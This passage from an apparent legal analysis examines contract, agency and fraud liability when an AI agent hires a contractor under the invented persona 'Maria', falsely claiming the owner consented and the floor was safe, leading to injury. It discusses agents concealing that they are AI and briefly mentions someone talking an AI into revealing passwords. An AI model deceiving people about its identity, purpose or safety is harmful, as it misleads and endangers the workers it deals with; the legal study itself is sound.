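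Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. He thought the answer was obvious, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept every malfunction. The majority thought this kind of test was artificial, because the traders had chosen a method of dealing that gave nobody a chance to check the price before a trade went through.

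The majority's approach makes sense for two trading programs but is hard to apply to an AI agent. The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output and Boonen's choices explained the price. With the AI agent, however, no programmer at the developer or the deployer chose to offer $335 for pictures of a warehouse. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that might "be said to have a mind of its own". UNCITRAL later considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

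The law could also treat the user as knowing whatever the software has read. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that if a company's bot copies a website's pages, including terms that forbid copying, the company has actual notice of those terms. By the same logic, if the retailer's agent had read the contractor's profile, the retailer would have notice of a cancellation fee stated there. This seems fair for contract terms, because the retailer would otherwise be better off sending software than an employee. Using the same rule to prove dishonesty, which is a question for the law of fraud, is more controversial.

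Some of this is easier in the warehouse job because one side of the deal is human. If the agent offers $3,350, a court can ask what the contractor thought on reading the offer, and it does not need to consider any programmer's state of mind.

By contrast, a contractor who makes a mistake, such as typing $30 instead of $300, can undo it under Section 10 of UETA if the software gave them no chance to catch or correct it. The contractor must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The platform's terms cannot take this right away. The retailer has no matching right when its agent makes the error, since UETA leaves that case to the ordinary law of mistake.

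### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the agent had promised the contractor $600, although the retailer had set a limit of $400. If a human assistant had done this, a court would ask whether the assistant had authority to bind the retailer. Software cannot have authority because it is not a legal person, but a court could apply the same rules by analogy. The retailer would want the court to do so because the agent exceeded its limit.

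To decide whether the software had actual authority, a court would have to consider what a human assistant given the same instructions could reasonably have believed, rather than what the software believed. An assistant told to spend at most $400 could not reasonably believe that the retailer was willing to pay $600.

Apparent authority could have bound the retailer if it had hired openly. Its name on the post, its account and its money in escrow might lead the contractor to believe the agent could agree to $600, and a private limit on the agent's authority would not change that. But the contractor thought the customer was Maria, and people cannot rely on the conduct of a company they have never heard of.

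Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency, a hidden principal may not rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been disclosed. The court would therefore ask whether $600 would have seemed within the agent's authority if the contractor had known about the retailer. It probably would have, because although the sum is high for an errand, a shop might well pay it for urgent information about a competitor.

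A related rule applies when a hidden principal has notice of the agent's conduct and knows that others may rely on it. If the principal does not take reasonable steps to tell them the facts, it is liable to those who justifiably rely on that conduct to their detriment. The rule would apply if a manager at the retailer had seen the $600 promise in the agent's log and said nothing while the contractor drove to the warehouse, even though the agent had no authority.

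The last route is ratification, which means approving an unauthorized deal afterwards. A company can ratify through its conduct, for example by using the photographs, but normally only if it knows the important facts. It also has to accept the deal as a whole, so it could not keep the photographs and reject the price. If the agent saved the files in a folder that nobody opened, the retailer would have a good argument that it had not ratified the deal.

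English law does not let a hidden principal ratify a contract. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant had authority to buy wheat up to a certain price for himself and another firm, but he paid more and bought in his own name. The firm agreed to the purchase the next day, but the House of Lords held that it could not ratify, because the merchant had not told the seller he was acting for anyone else. "Maria" did not mention the retailer either. The third American Restatement does allow a hidden principal to ratify.

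If a court takes the word "tool" in UETA's comments literally, it doesn't need these rules, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The agent's $600 offer would bind the retailer unless the law of mistake releases the retailer. This is harsher on users, particularly if an outsider has manipulated the agent, as Hannah Fry did when she talked Cass into revealing its passwords. The authority rules would protect a user who gave clear instructions a little better.

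For contract claims, the tool approach still seems preferable. It does not require courts to invent beliefs for software, and the contractor cannot see the agent's instructions anyway. The user can also protect itself easily, by putting only $400 in the account from which the agent pays. And the law of mistake is most likely to help in the worst cases, such as an offer of ten times the intended price.

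### What the contractor loses when Maria is software

An undisclosed principal is someone for whom an agent makes a contract without revealing that anyone else is involved. If the agent had authority, the principal is a party to the contract even if the other side did not know the principal existed. The contractor can therefore sue the retailer after discovering that the retailer was the principal.

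If Maria were human, the contractor could also sue her for the $335. An agent who conceals the principal is personally liable on the contract, because the other side thought it was dealing with the agent alone.

The contractor would have a different claim if Maria had said she was hiring for a named insurance company that had never heard of her. The insurer would owe nothing, but Maria would have to compensate the contractor. The law treats people who claim to act for someone else as promising that they have authority to do so, and Maria would have broken that promise, which lawyers call the implied warranty of authority.

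Both claims disappear when Maria is software, because the contractor can't sue software. This makes little difference if the retailer is easy to find and able to pay, but it matters a great deal if the account belongs to a company with no assets, or to someone abroad who registered under a false name. A human go-between would have been a second source of payment, and a court could have made them testify about who gave the instructions. With an AI agent, the contractor will probably depend on the platform's account records, and may need a court order to see them.

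The contractor can again have a second defendant if the deployer posts jobs through its own account. The deployer is a company, so it can be party to a contract. If it hires people in its own name for customers it does not mention, it looks much like a human agent of an undisclosed principal, and the contractor could pursue both the deployer and the retailer for the fee. A deployer that wants to avoid this should require its customers to use their own accounts and have the AI agent name them.

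### Contracts under an invented name

The retailer might still object that the contractor agreed to work for Maria and nobody else. Two English cases about swindlers show when a false name prevents a contract.

In *King's Norton Metal Co v Edridge, Merrett & Co* (1897), a man named Wallis ordered wire by post as "Hallam & Co". The firm did not exist, but its letterhead showed a large factory and listed several foreign depots. The sellers sent the wire, Wallis did not pay, and he resold it to an innocent buyer. The Court of Appeal held that the sellers had made a contract with Wallis, because they had meant to deal with whoever wrote the letters, and that was Wallis using another name. His fraud entitled the sellers to cancel the contract, but they had not done so before he resold the wire.

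*Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003) reached the opposite result. A swindler used a stolen driving licence to pose as a real man, Durlabh Patel, and acquired a car on credit. The finance company checked Patel's credit record before approving the written agreement. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the company had made no contract with the swindler, because the agreement named Patel as the customer and Patel had not agreed to anything. Hudson, who had innocently bought the car, bore the loss. The two dissenting judges would have held that there was a contract that the company could cancel, as in *King's Norton*.

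Like Hallam & Co, Maria is an invention, not a real surveyor whose identity the agent stole. The contractor meant to deal with whoever was sending the messages. In 1897 the sender was a man, but here it is a program, so the contractor must also show that the messages count as the retailer's. Section 9 of UETA treats them that way in most of the United States. An English court would have to reach the same result through the older reasoning about ticket machines and automated insurance policies.

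If the agent had used a real surveyor's name and licence number, *Shogun* would give the retailer a better argument in England that there was no contract, particularly if the parties had signed a written agreement. In both cases, though, the person arguing about whether a contract existed was the victim of the fraud or someone who had bought from the swindler. It would be odd for the retailer to make the argument, because it would be using its own agent's lie to avoid paying the person who believed it. A court would probably look for a way to reject the argument, and if it could not, the contractor could still claim the reasonable value of the work.

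### Who owes the $335

The retailer owes the contractor the fee. Its agent made an offer within the budget, the contractor accepted and delivered the photographs, and both UETA and the Model Law would attribute the offer to the retailer as the user. Neither Maria's false name nor the fake survey changes this. A false statement may allow the contractor to cancel the contract, but it doesn't allow the retailer, whose agent made the statement, to do so.

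The retailer's best remaining defence is illegality. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract to do something unlawful, and this job involved entering a building without the owner's permission. The contractor can answer that "Maria" said the owner had agreed, and courts are usually more lenient towards a party who did not know about the illegality. The broken door weakens that answer, because someone who has permission to enter can normally ask for a key. The retailer would say that the contractor must have realized something was wrong by the time the door was broken.

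The developer does not owe the fee, because it neither offered the job nor used the agent to fill it. The deployer does not owe it either, unless it posted the job from its own account. The platform is probably not a party to the contract. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal compared the exchange to a messaging application, whose owner does not become the users' agent when they make a deal on it. That conclusion depended partly on the exchange's terms, so a contractor should check what the marketplace promises in its terms. If the retailer's money is already in escrow, getting the platform to release it will be much quicker than suing for $335.

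## Cancelling the contract and recovering pay after a false statement

A contractor with a good claim to the $335 may still want to cancel the contract, for example after finding the warehouse locked and realizing that the owner never agreed to anything. Fraud would justify cancelling, but it is hard to prove because it depends on what somebody knew, and nobody at the retailer knew what "Maria" had written. However, American contract law allows rescission even for a false statement that the speaker honestly believed, as long as the statement was important enough.

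### When an honest mistake is enough

The usual version of the rule is in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Verkerke (2014) reprints most of the relevant sections in *Contract Doctrine, Theory & Practice*. Under section 164, people can cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation led them to agree to it and they were justified in relying on it. Under section 162, fraud depends on what the speaker knew and intended, but a statement is material if it would probably persuade a reasonable person to agree, whatever the speaker was thinking.

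The contractor can therefore avoid arguing about whether software knows or intends anything. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that contract law has long judged people by their outward conduct rather than their private thoughts.

The D.C. Circuit's *Barrer v. Women's National Bank* (1985) shows how the rule works. Lester Barrer had two days left to buy back his home, which the tax authorities had sold. The bank lent him $17,400 but stopped the cheque the same day, after the buyer of the house telephoned with details of Barrer's debts. Barrer lost the house and sued. The bank argued that he had innocently misdescribed his finances. For instance, he said he thought he was two months behind on his mortgage, when he was six.

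The court accepted that innocent misstatements can justify rescission, because if neither side is to blame, the one who made the false statement should bear the loss. But it sent the case back for trial because the magistrate had considered only whether Barrer's statements were false and material, not whether the bank had relied on them. The bank had not looked at a credit report before lending, and its president felt sorry for Barrer, so sympathy may have been the real reason for the loan.

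Hoffer (2024), in *Misrepresentation*, doubts that innocent misstatements need their own rule. The listener ends up with a false belief, just as in a case of mistake, so Hoffer would apply the same test and remedy to both unless there was fraud. That could make it harder for the contractor to cancel, since the law of mistake normally covers only errors about a basic assumption of the deal.

An AI agent's false statements often resemble those of the bookseller in an example from CALI's *Fraud and Misrepresentation*. The bookseller tells a customer that a $4,000 copy of *Oliver Twist* is a first edition, without knowing or checking. It is a third edition worth about $2,000. According to CALI, the customer has a case in contract but not in tort, because the bookseller did not intend to deceive. This seems generous to the bookseller, since section 162 also treats people as fraudulent if they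 know they have no basis for what they assert. The customer doesn't need to prove fraud to get the money back.

### The four lies

The D.C. Circuit explained that a misrepresentation can concern past or present facts, including the speaker's state of mind, but not future ones. The statement has to contribute substantially to the decision to agree, but it need not be the only reason.

The lie about danger meets this test most easily. "The floor is clear" is an assertion about the present, and it is false because there is a pit. Most people would want to know about a pit before agreeing to walk around a building, and the contractor could not look inside beforehand. Even a careless contractor would usually be justified in relying on the statement, because carelessness defeats a claim only if it falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.

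If the agent had written "it should be fine in there", the retailer could call that an opinion, which people usually can't rely on. But under section 168, a listener may reasonably take an opinion to mean that the speaker knows of nothing that contradicts it, and the agent had the site plan. Section 169 also allows reliance on the opinion of someone who seems to have special skill. Maria falsely claimed to be a surveyor, which would make her opinion about a floor more credible.

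The contractor should also succeed on the lie about purpose, at least about the owner having agreed to the visit. The contractor must have been justified in believing Maria when taking the job, and had not yet seen the locked door, which the retailer would argue should have revealed the lie. The door matters more to whether the contractor later lost the right to cancel. Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors, in *Chapter 9 key facts checklists*, note that in English law people lose this right if they affirm the contract or wait too long, and American courts take a similar view. The mural painter whom Luna hired probably affirmed the contract by finishing the wall after learning that Luna was an AI.

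The promise of $335 is hard to treat as a false statement because it concerns the future and it is unclear what software intends. "The money is already in escrow" would be easier to treat as one, because it is either true or false when the agent writes it.

A contractor wouldn't take the job because the customer is called Maria. Her claimed profession matters more, because an insurance surveyor has an ordinary reason to photograph a warehouse, and this makes the story about the owner's permission believable. It is less clear whether it matters that Maria is not human.

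If the retailer argued that these were the software's statements and not its own, it would be odd for a court to agree after treating the agent's offer as the retailer's. Even if the court did agree, section 164 also covers lies by non-parties. The contractor could still cancel unless the retailer acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and had either given value or relied materially on the deal. A retailer that has not paid would have difficulty showing that it gave value, unless the court counted its promise to pay.

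### Keeping quiet about being software

Suppose the agent had used no name and let the contractor assume that a person was hiring. Under section 161, silence counts as a false assertion only in a few situations. One is where the speaker knows that the truth would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and staying silent falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. Another is where an earlier statement would mislead without the missing fact. This second situation could cover an agent that had written "I'll meet you there", since the contractor would expect a person to show up.

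Silence counts as a false statement only if the silent party actually knows the undisclosed fact, as the D.C. Circuit held in Barrer's case. The retailer certainly knows that it is using an AI agent, so the contractor can meet this requirement for that omission, even though it is the less harmful one. But if the agent had said nothing about the floor, a retailer that never opened the site plan could say that it did not know about the pit. The contractor would then need the court to treat the retailer as knowing whatever was in its agent's files.

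The retailer must also know that the contractor is mistaken, and whether it does depends on where it advertises. Workers on a marketplace built for AI agents should expect to deal with them, although RentAHuman labels nearly every post "human", which undermines this argument. A business contacted through Yelp has no such reason to expect an AI agent. If the retailer tells its agent never to reveal what it is, the contractor can also rely on section 160, under which deliberately preventing someone from learning a fact amounts to denying it.

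The harder question is whether it is material that the hirer is software. A California appeal court faced a similar question in *Reed v. King* (1983), which Verkerke reprints. Dorris Reed paid $76,000 for a house whose seller knew, but did not tell her, that a woman and four children had been murdered there ten years earlier. Reed said the house was worth only $65,000 because of its history. The court weighed the seriousness of the harm, whether it was fair to expect buyers to find out for themselves, and the risk of making contracts unstable. It let her case go ahead, largely because she alleged a measurable loss of value. It declined to decide whether a buyer who was merely upset would have a case.

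A worker who dislikes working for software is usually in the position the court left open. The best argument against the worker is that someone who does ordinary work for the agreed fee has lost nothing. If any strong preference were enough to cancel a contract, people could cancel after discovering a customer's politics or religion. The law of hidden principals also supports this view. In *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018), the Colorado Supreme Court adopted official commentary according to which people mostly decide whether to contract based on the price, the other terms and how likely the other side is to perform.

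But that last factor also helps the worker. If the customer is software, there may be nobody to answer a question about safety, and nobody to sue except the account holder. A reasonable person could well care about that before entering an unfamiliar building. The worker can also use the second definition of materiality in section 162, which covers a statement the speaker knows is likely to persuade this person, even if it would not persuade others. Luna's stated reason for keeping quiet comes close to an admission of that knowledge.

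The Restatement does not require financial loss for rescission. District of Columbia law requires detriment, but not necessarily financial loss, because the D.C. Circuit defined detriment to include getting something significantly different from what one reasonably expected.

If the work is routine and the contractor is paid, an AI agent's silence about being an AI will probably not justify rescission on its own. The contractor has a much stronger case after asking "Are you a person?" and getting a false yes, because the agent has then made a false statement and the question shows that the answer mattered to the contractor. Statutes that require disclosure could make silence grounds for rescission too.

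### Falsely denying a principal

The agent may also hide which company it is acting for. In *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (New York Court of Appeals, 1914), a company wanted paving blocks from a competitor but feared the competitor would refuse to quote a price, so it sent a man named Booth to order them in his own name. The blocks were defective, and when the hidden buyer sued, the seller said it would never have knowingly sold to a rival.

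Judge Cardozo rejected this defence. The seller had meant to deal with Booth and did deal with him, and nobody had asked Booth whom he was buying for. Cardozo added that a false denial when asked might make the contract voidable. He left open whether such a lie would always be serious enough to justify cancelling a contract that both sides had already performed.

Section 6.11(4) of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets two conditions for cancelling the contract. The agent must falsely represent that they are not acting for a principal, and the agent or the principal must have notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal.

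The Colorado Supreme Court applied these conditions strictly. Rocky Mountain Exploration had fallen out with Tracker, a company that had tried to buy its share of some oil and gas leases. Another company, Lario, bought the share instead and passed three quarters of it to Tracker. Lario and Tracker had agreed to keep Tracker's role secret, and Tracker's lawyers removed the metadata from its documents. Rocky Mountain sued the lawyers and others when it found out, but lost.

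The majority held that section 6.11(4) did not apply because it covers only undisclosed principals. The contract mentioned Lario's unnamed "partners", so Tracker was an unidentified principal: the seller had notice of a principal but did not know who it was. The majority also found no sufficiently "definite and specific" statement that Lario was acting alone. Justice Márquez dissented, joined by one colleague. She thought that a mention of partners did not clearly reveal an agency, that the seller had no duty to investigate, and that a jury should decide whether the conduct as a whole was misleading.

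On the majority's approach, Maria's story might protect the retailer. Insurance surveyors usually work for someone else, so the contractor arguably had notice of a principal but was wrong about which one. The contractor would also have to show that someone had notice that the contractor would refuse to work for this retailer, and there is no sign of that. Because software is not an agent in law, a court could apply the section to it only by analogy.

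The section would be useful in a narrower case, where the contractor writes, "I don't work for that retailer, they cheated me last year. Are you hiring for them?" and the agent replies that it is hiring only for itself. Otherwise the contractor should rely on the ordinary rules of misrepresentation. Márquez noted that an agent can also commit fraud by lying about which principal is involved, and Maria's invented employer would be an example.

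### What cancelling is worth

After rescission, the contractor can return any deposit. Because the retailer cannot return an afternoon's work, a court would order it to pay the reasonable value of the services. The contractor may also recover travel costs, although courts are less consistent about expenses that did not benefit the other side.

The agreed price is good evidence of what the work was worth, but the two can differ. The $25 in the table is the median price that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman, and the $500 is an invented price for a photographer who knew about the pit.

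| Claim | Work | Travel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreed price | $300 | $35 | $335 |
| Rescission, valuing the work at the agreed price | $300 | $35 | $335 |
| Rescission, valuing the work at the marketplace median | $25 | $35 | $60 |
| Rescission, valuing the work at a price for known danger | $500 | $35 | $535 |

Suing for the price is usually the better choice once the work is finished. The contractor doesn't need to prove what warehouse photographs are worth, and can claim the full price even if it is more than their market value. Rescission makes more sense if the lie led the contractor to accept too little, or if the contract contains a bad term, such as a promise to cover the customer's losses.

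Cancelling is most useful before the work is done. A contractor who discovers the truth at the locked door can refuse to go in and use the misrepresentation as a defence if the retailer complains of a broken contract. A worker who has finished an ordinary job and received a fair fee gains nothing by cancelling, because the fee offsets the value of the work. The argument that paid workers lose nothing is therefore stronger as an argument about remedies than about whether the false statement was material.

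Neither claim covers the $18,000 in medical bills. The D.C. Circuit noted that in some places, including the District of Columbia, a person misled by a material misstatement must choose between rescission and tort damages. An injured contractor who rescinds to recover a few hundred dollars therefore risks giving up a large tort claim.

### The English rule

English courts could also cancel a contract for an innocent misrepresentation, but for a long time they could not add damages, only an indemnity for costs the contract itself obliged the innocent party to pay. In *Whittington v Seale-Hayne* (1900), poultry breeders leased a farm after the landlord wrongly assured them it was sanitary. They recovered rent, rates and the cost of repairs, but not the value of their dead birds or their manager's medical expenses. *Innocent Misrepresentation*, a working paper by the Law Reform Commission of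 Western Australia, quotes an English committee that criticized the distinction as artificial.

Under section 1 of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, performing the contract no longer prevents rescission. Section 2(1) lets someone claim damages if they enter a contract because of the other party's misrepresentation and suffer loss as a result. The contractor does not have to prove dishonesty or carelessness. The other party is liable unless it proves that it believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to believe it, up to the time of the contract.

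The damages can also be large. According to notes to the Act published by PacLII, courts use the same measure as for fraud, following the Court of Appeal's 1991 decision in *Royscot Trust v Rogerson*. This means courts try to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the contract. In the warehouse example, the contractor would have had no medical bills, no trip to pay for and no broken door. If the contractor has to pay the owner for the door, the loss is $18,000 + $35 + $3,000 = $21,035. This excludes the $300 fee, which the contractor would not have earned without the contract.

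Poole and colleagues call this generous measure controversial. The retailer would certainly dispute liability for the door, and might argue that the contractor should have looked where they were walking. But the claim is still far more valuable than the American remedy of rescission. The contractor could bring the claim only against the other party to the contract, not against the developer or a deployer that did not do the hiring.

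If the misrepresentation was not fraudulent, section 2(2) lets a judge keep the contract in force and award damages in place of rescission. Under section 3, a term that excludes liability for misrepresentation has no effect unless the party relying on it shows that it is reasonable, so adding "our agent may be wrong" to its terms would not automatically protect the retailer. Singapore has its own version of the Act with matching headings (Singapore Statutes Online).

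The retailer would first argue that it made no representation. An article in the New Law Journal describes the requirement as a false statement by a party "or their agent", which does not obviously cover software. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as the business's own. But someone with no knowledge of the subject who merely passes on AI output, labelled as such, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Maria fits neither description exactly, because the retailer did not present her as its representative or label her messages as AI output. A court should still attribute her statements to the retailer, because it used the software to make this contract and now has the photographs.

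The retailer would then have to prove that it believed "the facts represented", as the Act requires. Trust in its agent would not meet this test, because that is a belief about the agent rather than the floor. But if a manager had read a site plan that showed no pit and believed that the floor was clear, the retailer could satisfy the test even if it had never seen Maria's message.

In the warehouse example, however, the site plan marks the pit. The retailer is then in a worse position than the barge owner in *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), whose manager at least believed what he said. The manager overstated how much the barges could carry, relying on an incorrect figure he remembered from Lloyd's Register, a standard reference work. He had seen the ships' own documents, which gave the right figure, so the Court of Appeal held that the owner had not proved reasonable grounds for believing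 the incorrect one.

The defence fails for the statement that the owner had agreed to the visit. The agent made this up, so nobody at the retailer could have believed it before the contract was made. Unless courts interpret the wording more loosely for automated statements, a business that lets software negotiate without anyone reading its messages will be liable under section 2(1) for almost anything the software invents.

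## Fraud and negligent misstatement when no human knew of the lie

Most American states have no equivalent of section 2(1), so a contractor there who wants to recover more than the fee for Maria's lies has to sue in tort. Fraud is the most valuable claim because it covers financial loss as well as injury, can lead to punitive damages, and doesn't require the defendant to be a party to the contract, so the contractor could also sue the deployer or the developer. But fraud requires somebody to have been dishonest, and no human knew what the agent had written.

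### What fraud requires

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a Court of Appeal case about a company prospectus, Lord Justice Cotton listed what a claimant must show to establish the English tort of deceit. The statement must be untrue, the defendant must have intended people to act on it, and the defendant must have known it was untrue or not cared. The claimant must also have relied on it and lost something as a result. American courts use much the same list and call the guilty state of mind "scienter".

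The contractor's main obstacle is proving scienter. The other elements of fraud are easier to show. The statement was false because the floor was not clear, and the contractor relied on it and fell into the pit. The retailer sent the agent to hire somebody, so it presumably intended that person to act on the agent's messages, even though it did not know what they would contain.

The modern test for scienter comes from the House of Lords' *Derry v Peek* (1889). In 1883, the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. The company in fact needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, but the directors assumed this was a formality because the Board had already seen their plans without objecting. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry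 Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief, but the House of Lords reversed.

According to Lord Herschell, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or is reckless, meaning "careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as a form of disbelief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. An honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable, although a very unreasonable belief may make a court doubt that anyone held it. Motive is irrelevant, so the retailer could not defend itself by saying it only wanted photographs and wished the contractor no harm.

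Herschell reached this result reluctantly. He saw a good case for making company promoters liable for careless statements, but thought Parliament would have to do it. Parliament did so for prospectuses the next year, and for contracts generally in the Misrepresentation Act 1967.

The contractor could base an ambitious argument on Herschell's wording. He wrote that a false statement is fraudulent unless there is an honest belief in its truth. Nobody at the retailer believed that the floor was clear, because nobody there had thought about it, and software has no beliefs in law. Taken literally, Herschell's words would make the retailer liable for fraud whenever its agent got something wrong in a message that no human had read. A court would almost certainly reject this argument, because it would make fraud easier to prove against a retailer that never saw the message than against a manager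 who carelessly wrote it. Herschell was also describing people who know what they are stating, and later judges did not apply his words to people who were unaware that anyone was making a statement for them.

### When one person knows and another speaks

Courts had already faced a similar problem with human agents. In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), an agent letting a furnished house told the tenant there was nothing objectionable about it. The owner knew there was a brothel next door, but the agent did not. The court found no fraud. *Agency-Fraud*, a comment on these cases in the Washington University Law Quarterly, explains that the judges would have decided differently if the owner had authorized the statement or had kept the agent ignorant in order to deceive. Two years later, another English court reached the opposite result on similar facts, and lawyers argued about the point for more than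 a century.

The Court of Appeal settled this question for England in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952). An estate agent, Skinner, told a couple that any building society would lend £1,200 on a bungalow, and they bought it for £2,400. Cracks soon appeared, and it emerged that the building had already subsided four times. The owner, Strain, knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue but didn't know Skinner had made it. The trial judge, Mr Justice Devlin, disbelieved some of Strain's evidence but cleared both men of fraud, in Strain's case "with reservations". The buyers argued that an owner and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's statement together amounted to fraud.

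The plaintiffs in *Armstrong v Strain* lost. Lord Justice Birkett quoted Devlin's view that a court cannot combine "an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty". Deceit requires a person to be fully conscious of a fact, which Devlin's trial judgment had distinguished from knowing it only in the sense of having heard it once and stored it somewhere in memory.

These cases would help the retailer if a manager had visited the warehouse, knew about the pit and forgot to tell the agent. Forgetting is not fraud, whether the retailer uses software or an estate agent. But if the manager had removed the site plan from the agent's files so that the agent would reassure anyone who asked, the retailer would be liable for fraud. This is easier to do with software than with a human assistant, who might ask why the plan was missing.

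The comparison is less useful for the warehouse example, because the agent both had the site plan and wrote the false message. If a human assistant had read the plan and sent that message, the assistant would have lied, and the question would be whether the retailer is vicariously liable for the fraud, which is the subject of section 7.08 of the third Restatement of agency. In *Armstrong*, one innocent person had the knowledge and another made the statement. The case does not settle what happens when both the knowledge and the statement are in a program, which can be neither innocent nor guilty. The majority in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's knowledge, but no programmer chose Maria's words.

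Lord Justice Singleton also warned that if one officer of a company makes a false statement while many others know the truth, a court may well find that the officer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. A deployer could face such a finding if its engineers kept a file of complaints that the agent invented safety assurances while its sales staff told customers that the agent never made things up.

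### Imputed knowledge in the United States

Under section 5.03 of the American Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal generally has notice of what an agent knows, or has reason to know, if it is material to the agent's duties. A plan that marks a pit is material to hiring someone to walk around the building. If a court applied the rule to software by analogy, the retailer would have notice of the pit, just as Atkinson argues that a company has notice of the website terms its bot has copied.

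But a party can have notice of a fact without being dishonest about it. In Devlin's terms, the retailer would know about the pit only in the sense that the information was stored somewhere it could look. That might be enough for a rule about warning people of known dangers, but it should not be enough for fraud unless American courts reject the reasoning in *Armstrong*.

According to *Agency-Fraud*, the American textbook writers Tiffany and Mechem both thought the owner should be liable on facts like those in *Armstrong*, and Tiffany defended this with the idea of a "composite mind". *Agency-Fraud* also reports that an extensive search found no American decision on the point.

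The first Restatement of Agency, from 1933, had a rule that suits AI agents fairly well. A principal who intended an agent to make a statement that the principal knew was false was liable as if the principal had lied. A principal who did not intend this but should have known that the agent would make false statements was liable as if negligent. A court could apply this rule without deciding what the software knew, because the rule depends on what the retailer intended or should have expected.

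States also disagreed about scienter. When the comment appeared, most followed *Derry*, but in some a careless statement was enough for deceit, and in others a person could be liable for a false statement almost without fault. Even the courts that followed *Derry* counted it as fraud to assert something while aware of not knowing whether it was true. That rule is promising for the contractor, because "the floor is clear" sounds like something said by someone who has checked. The contractor's lawyer would still need to confirm the state's current law.

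### The Legal Statement on deceit

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce limited its Legal Statement to non-deliberate harm, but the Statement also covers deceit. According to the passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if somebody who developed or used the AI meant it to produce the falsehood, or did not care whether its output was true. That person must also have wanted someone to believe the statement.

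The user may not need to know the exact words of the lie. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the user needs only sufficient knowledge of the representation's "parameters" and an intention that others act on it. A retailer that typed "invent whatever cover story you need" would probably know enough, even if it had never heard of Maria, but one that typed "get photographs of the inside" would not.

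The contractor would first have to show that the statement was the retailer's. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. This gap matters less if a human adopts the statement. If a manager sees "the floor is clear" in the log and repeats it to the contractor, a court can ask what the manager believed, as it would in a case without an AI.

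The developer is very unlikely to be liable for deceit, because it doesn't know the warehouse exists and has no belief about its floor. The deployer is at greater risk of liability if its standing instructions tell the agent to claim to be human, since it then intends that falsehood in every conversation. But the contractor would find this lie harder to connect to the pit than any of Maria's others.

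### When ignoring warnings becomes recklessness

The contractor's most realistic way to prove fraud is to show that the business was reckless. Recklessness has to mean more than using an AI agent while knowing that such agents sometimes make things up, or almost every business that uses one would be reckless. A retailer can care about the truth and still use an imperfect tool, just as it can employ an assistant with a poor memory.

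The retailer's position gets worse as its knowledge becomes more specific. Suppose the agent has hired 200 people, told each one that the site was safe, and had no basis for saying so in ten cases. The retailer reads the complaints and changes nothing. It now knows that about 5% of these assurances have no basis, but not which ones. When the agent tells the next worker that the site is safe, the retailer could say that it honestly believed this, because 95% of the earlier assurances had a basis.

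That defence is weak in the United States. The agent stated without qualification that the floor was clear, and the retailer knew that no human had checked. A court could therefore treat the retailer as making a statement while aware that it did not know whether it was true. An English court would be more likely to ask whether the retailer had stopped caring about the truth, and would treat the ten complaints as evidence that it had.

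How the retailer responded would probably matter more than the exact percentage. Herschell thought that people who shut their eyes to the facts, or purposely avoid inquiring, are as fraudulent as those who knowingly lie. A retailer that switched off the agent's message logs after the complaints so that nobody would have to read them fits this description. A retailer that made the agent check the site plan before answering safety questions and tested the change would not be reckless, even if the next answer was wrong. The hardest case is a manager who reads the complaints, means to act on them and forgets, which under *Derry* is carelessness rather than fraud.

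Andon Labs sensibly gave up Luna's unreliable voice system, so it would be hard to call the company reckless about later telephone calls. Its position would have been much worse if it had learned that Luna was telling job applicants it was human and had let the interviews continue.

Who received the warning also matters. A complaint that reaches only the platform does not show that the retailer stopped caring. A deployer hears from many customers, so it may become reckless before any one of them does. The warning must also concern the relevant kind of falsehood, since complaints about unpaid fees would be weak evidence of whether the deployer cared if floors were safe.

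### Replacing intention with reasonable care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people who use AI could escape liability under rules about intention, because the software has no intentions. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care.

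Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law requires proof of a state of mind. In American defamation law, for instance, public figures have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people who are afraid of being sued may keep quiet about things that are true and important. Software has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its output the same protection. They also argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

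The presumption about consequences would not help the contractor much. It would establish that the agent intended the contractor to walk across the floor, but fraud also requires knowledge that the floor was dangerous. The standard of reasonable care would help a lot more, because the retailer would have to explain why it let the agent answer safety questions without checking a plan the retailer already had.

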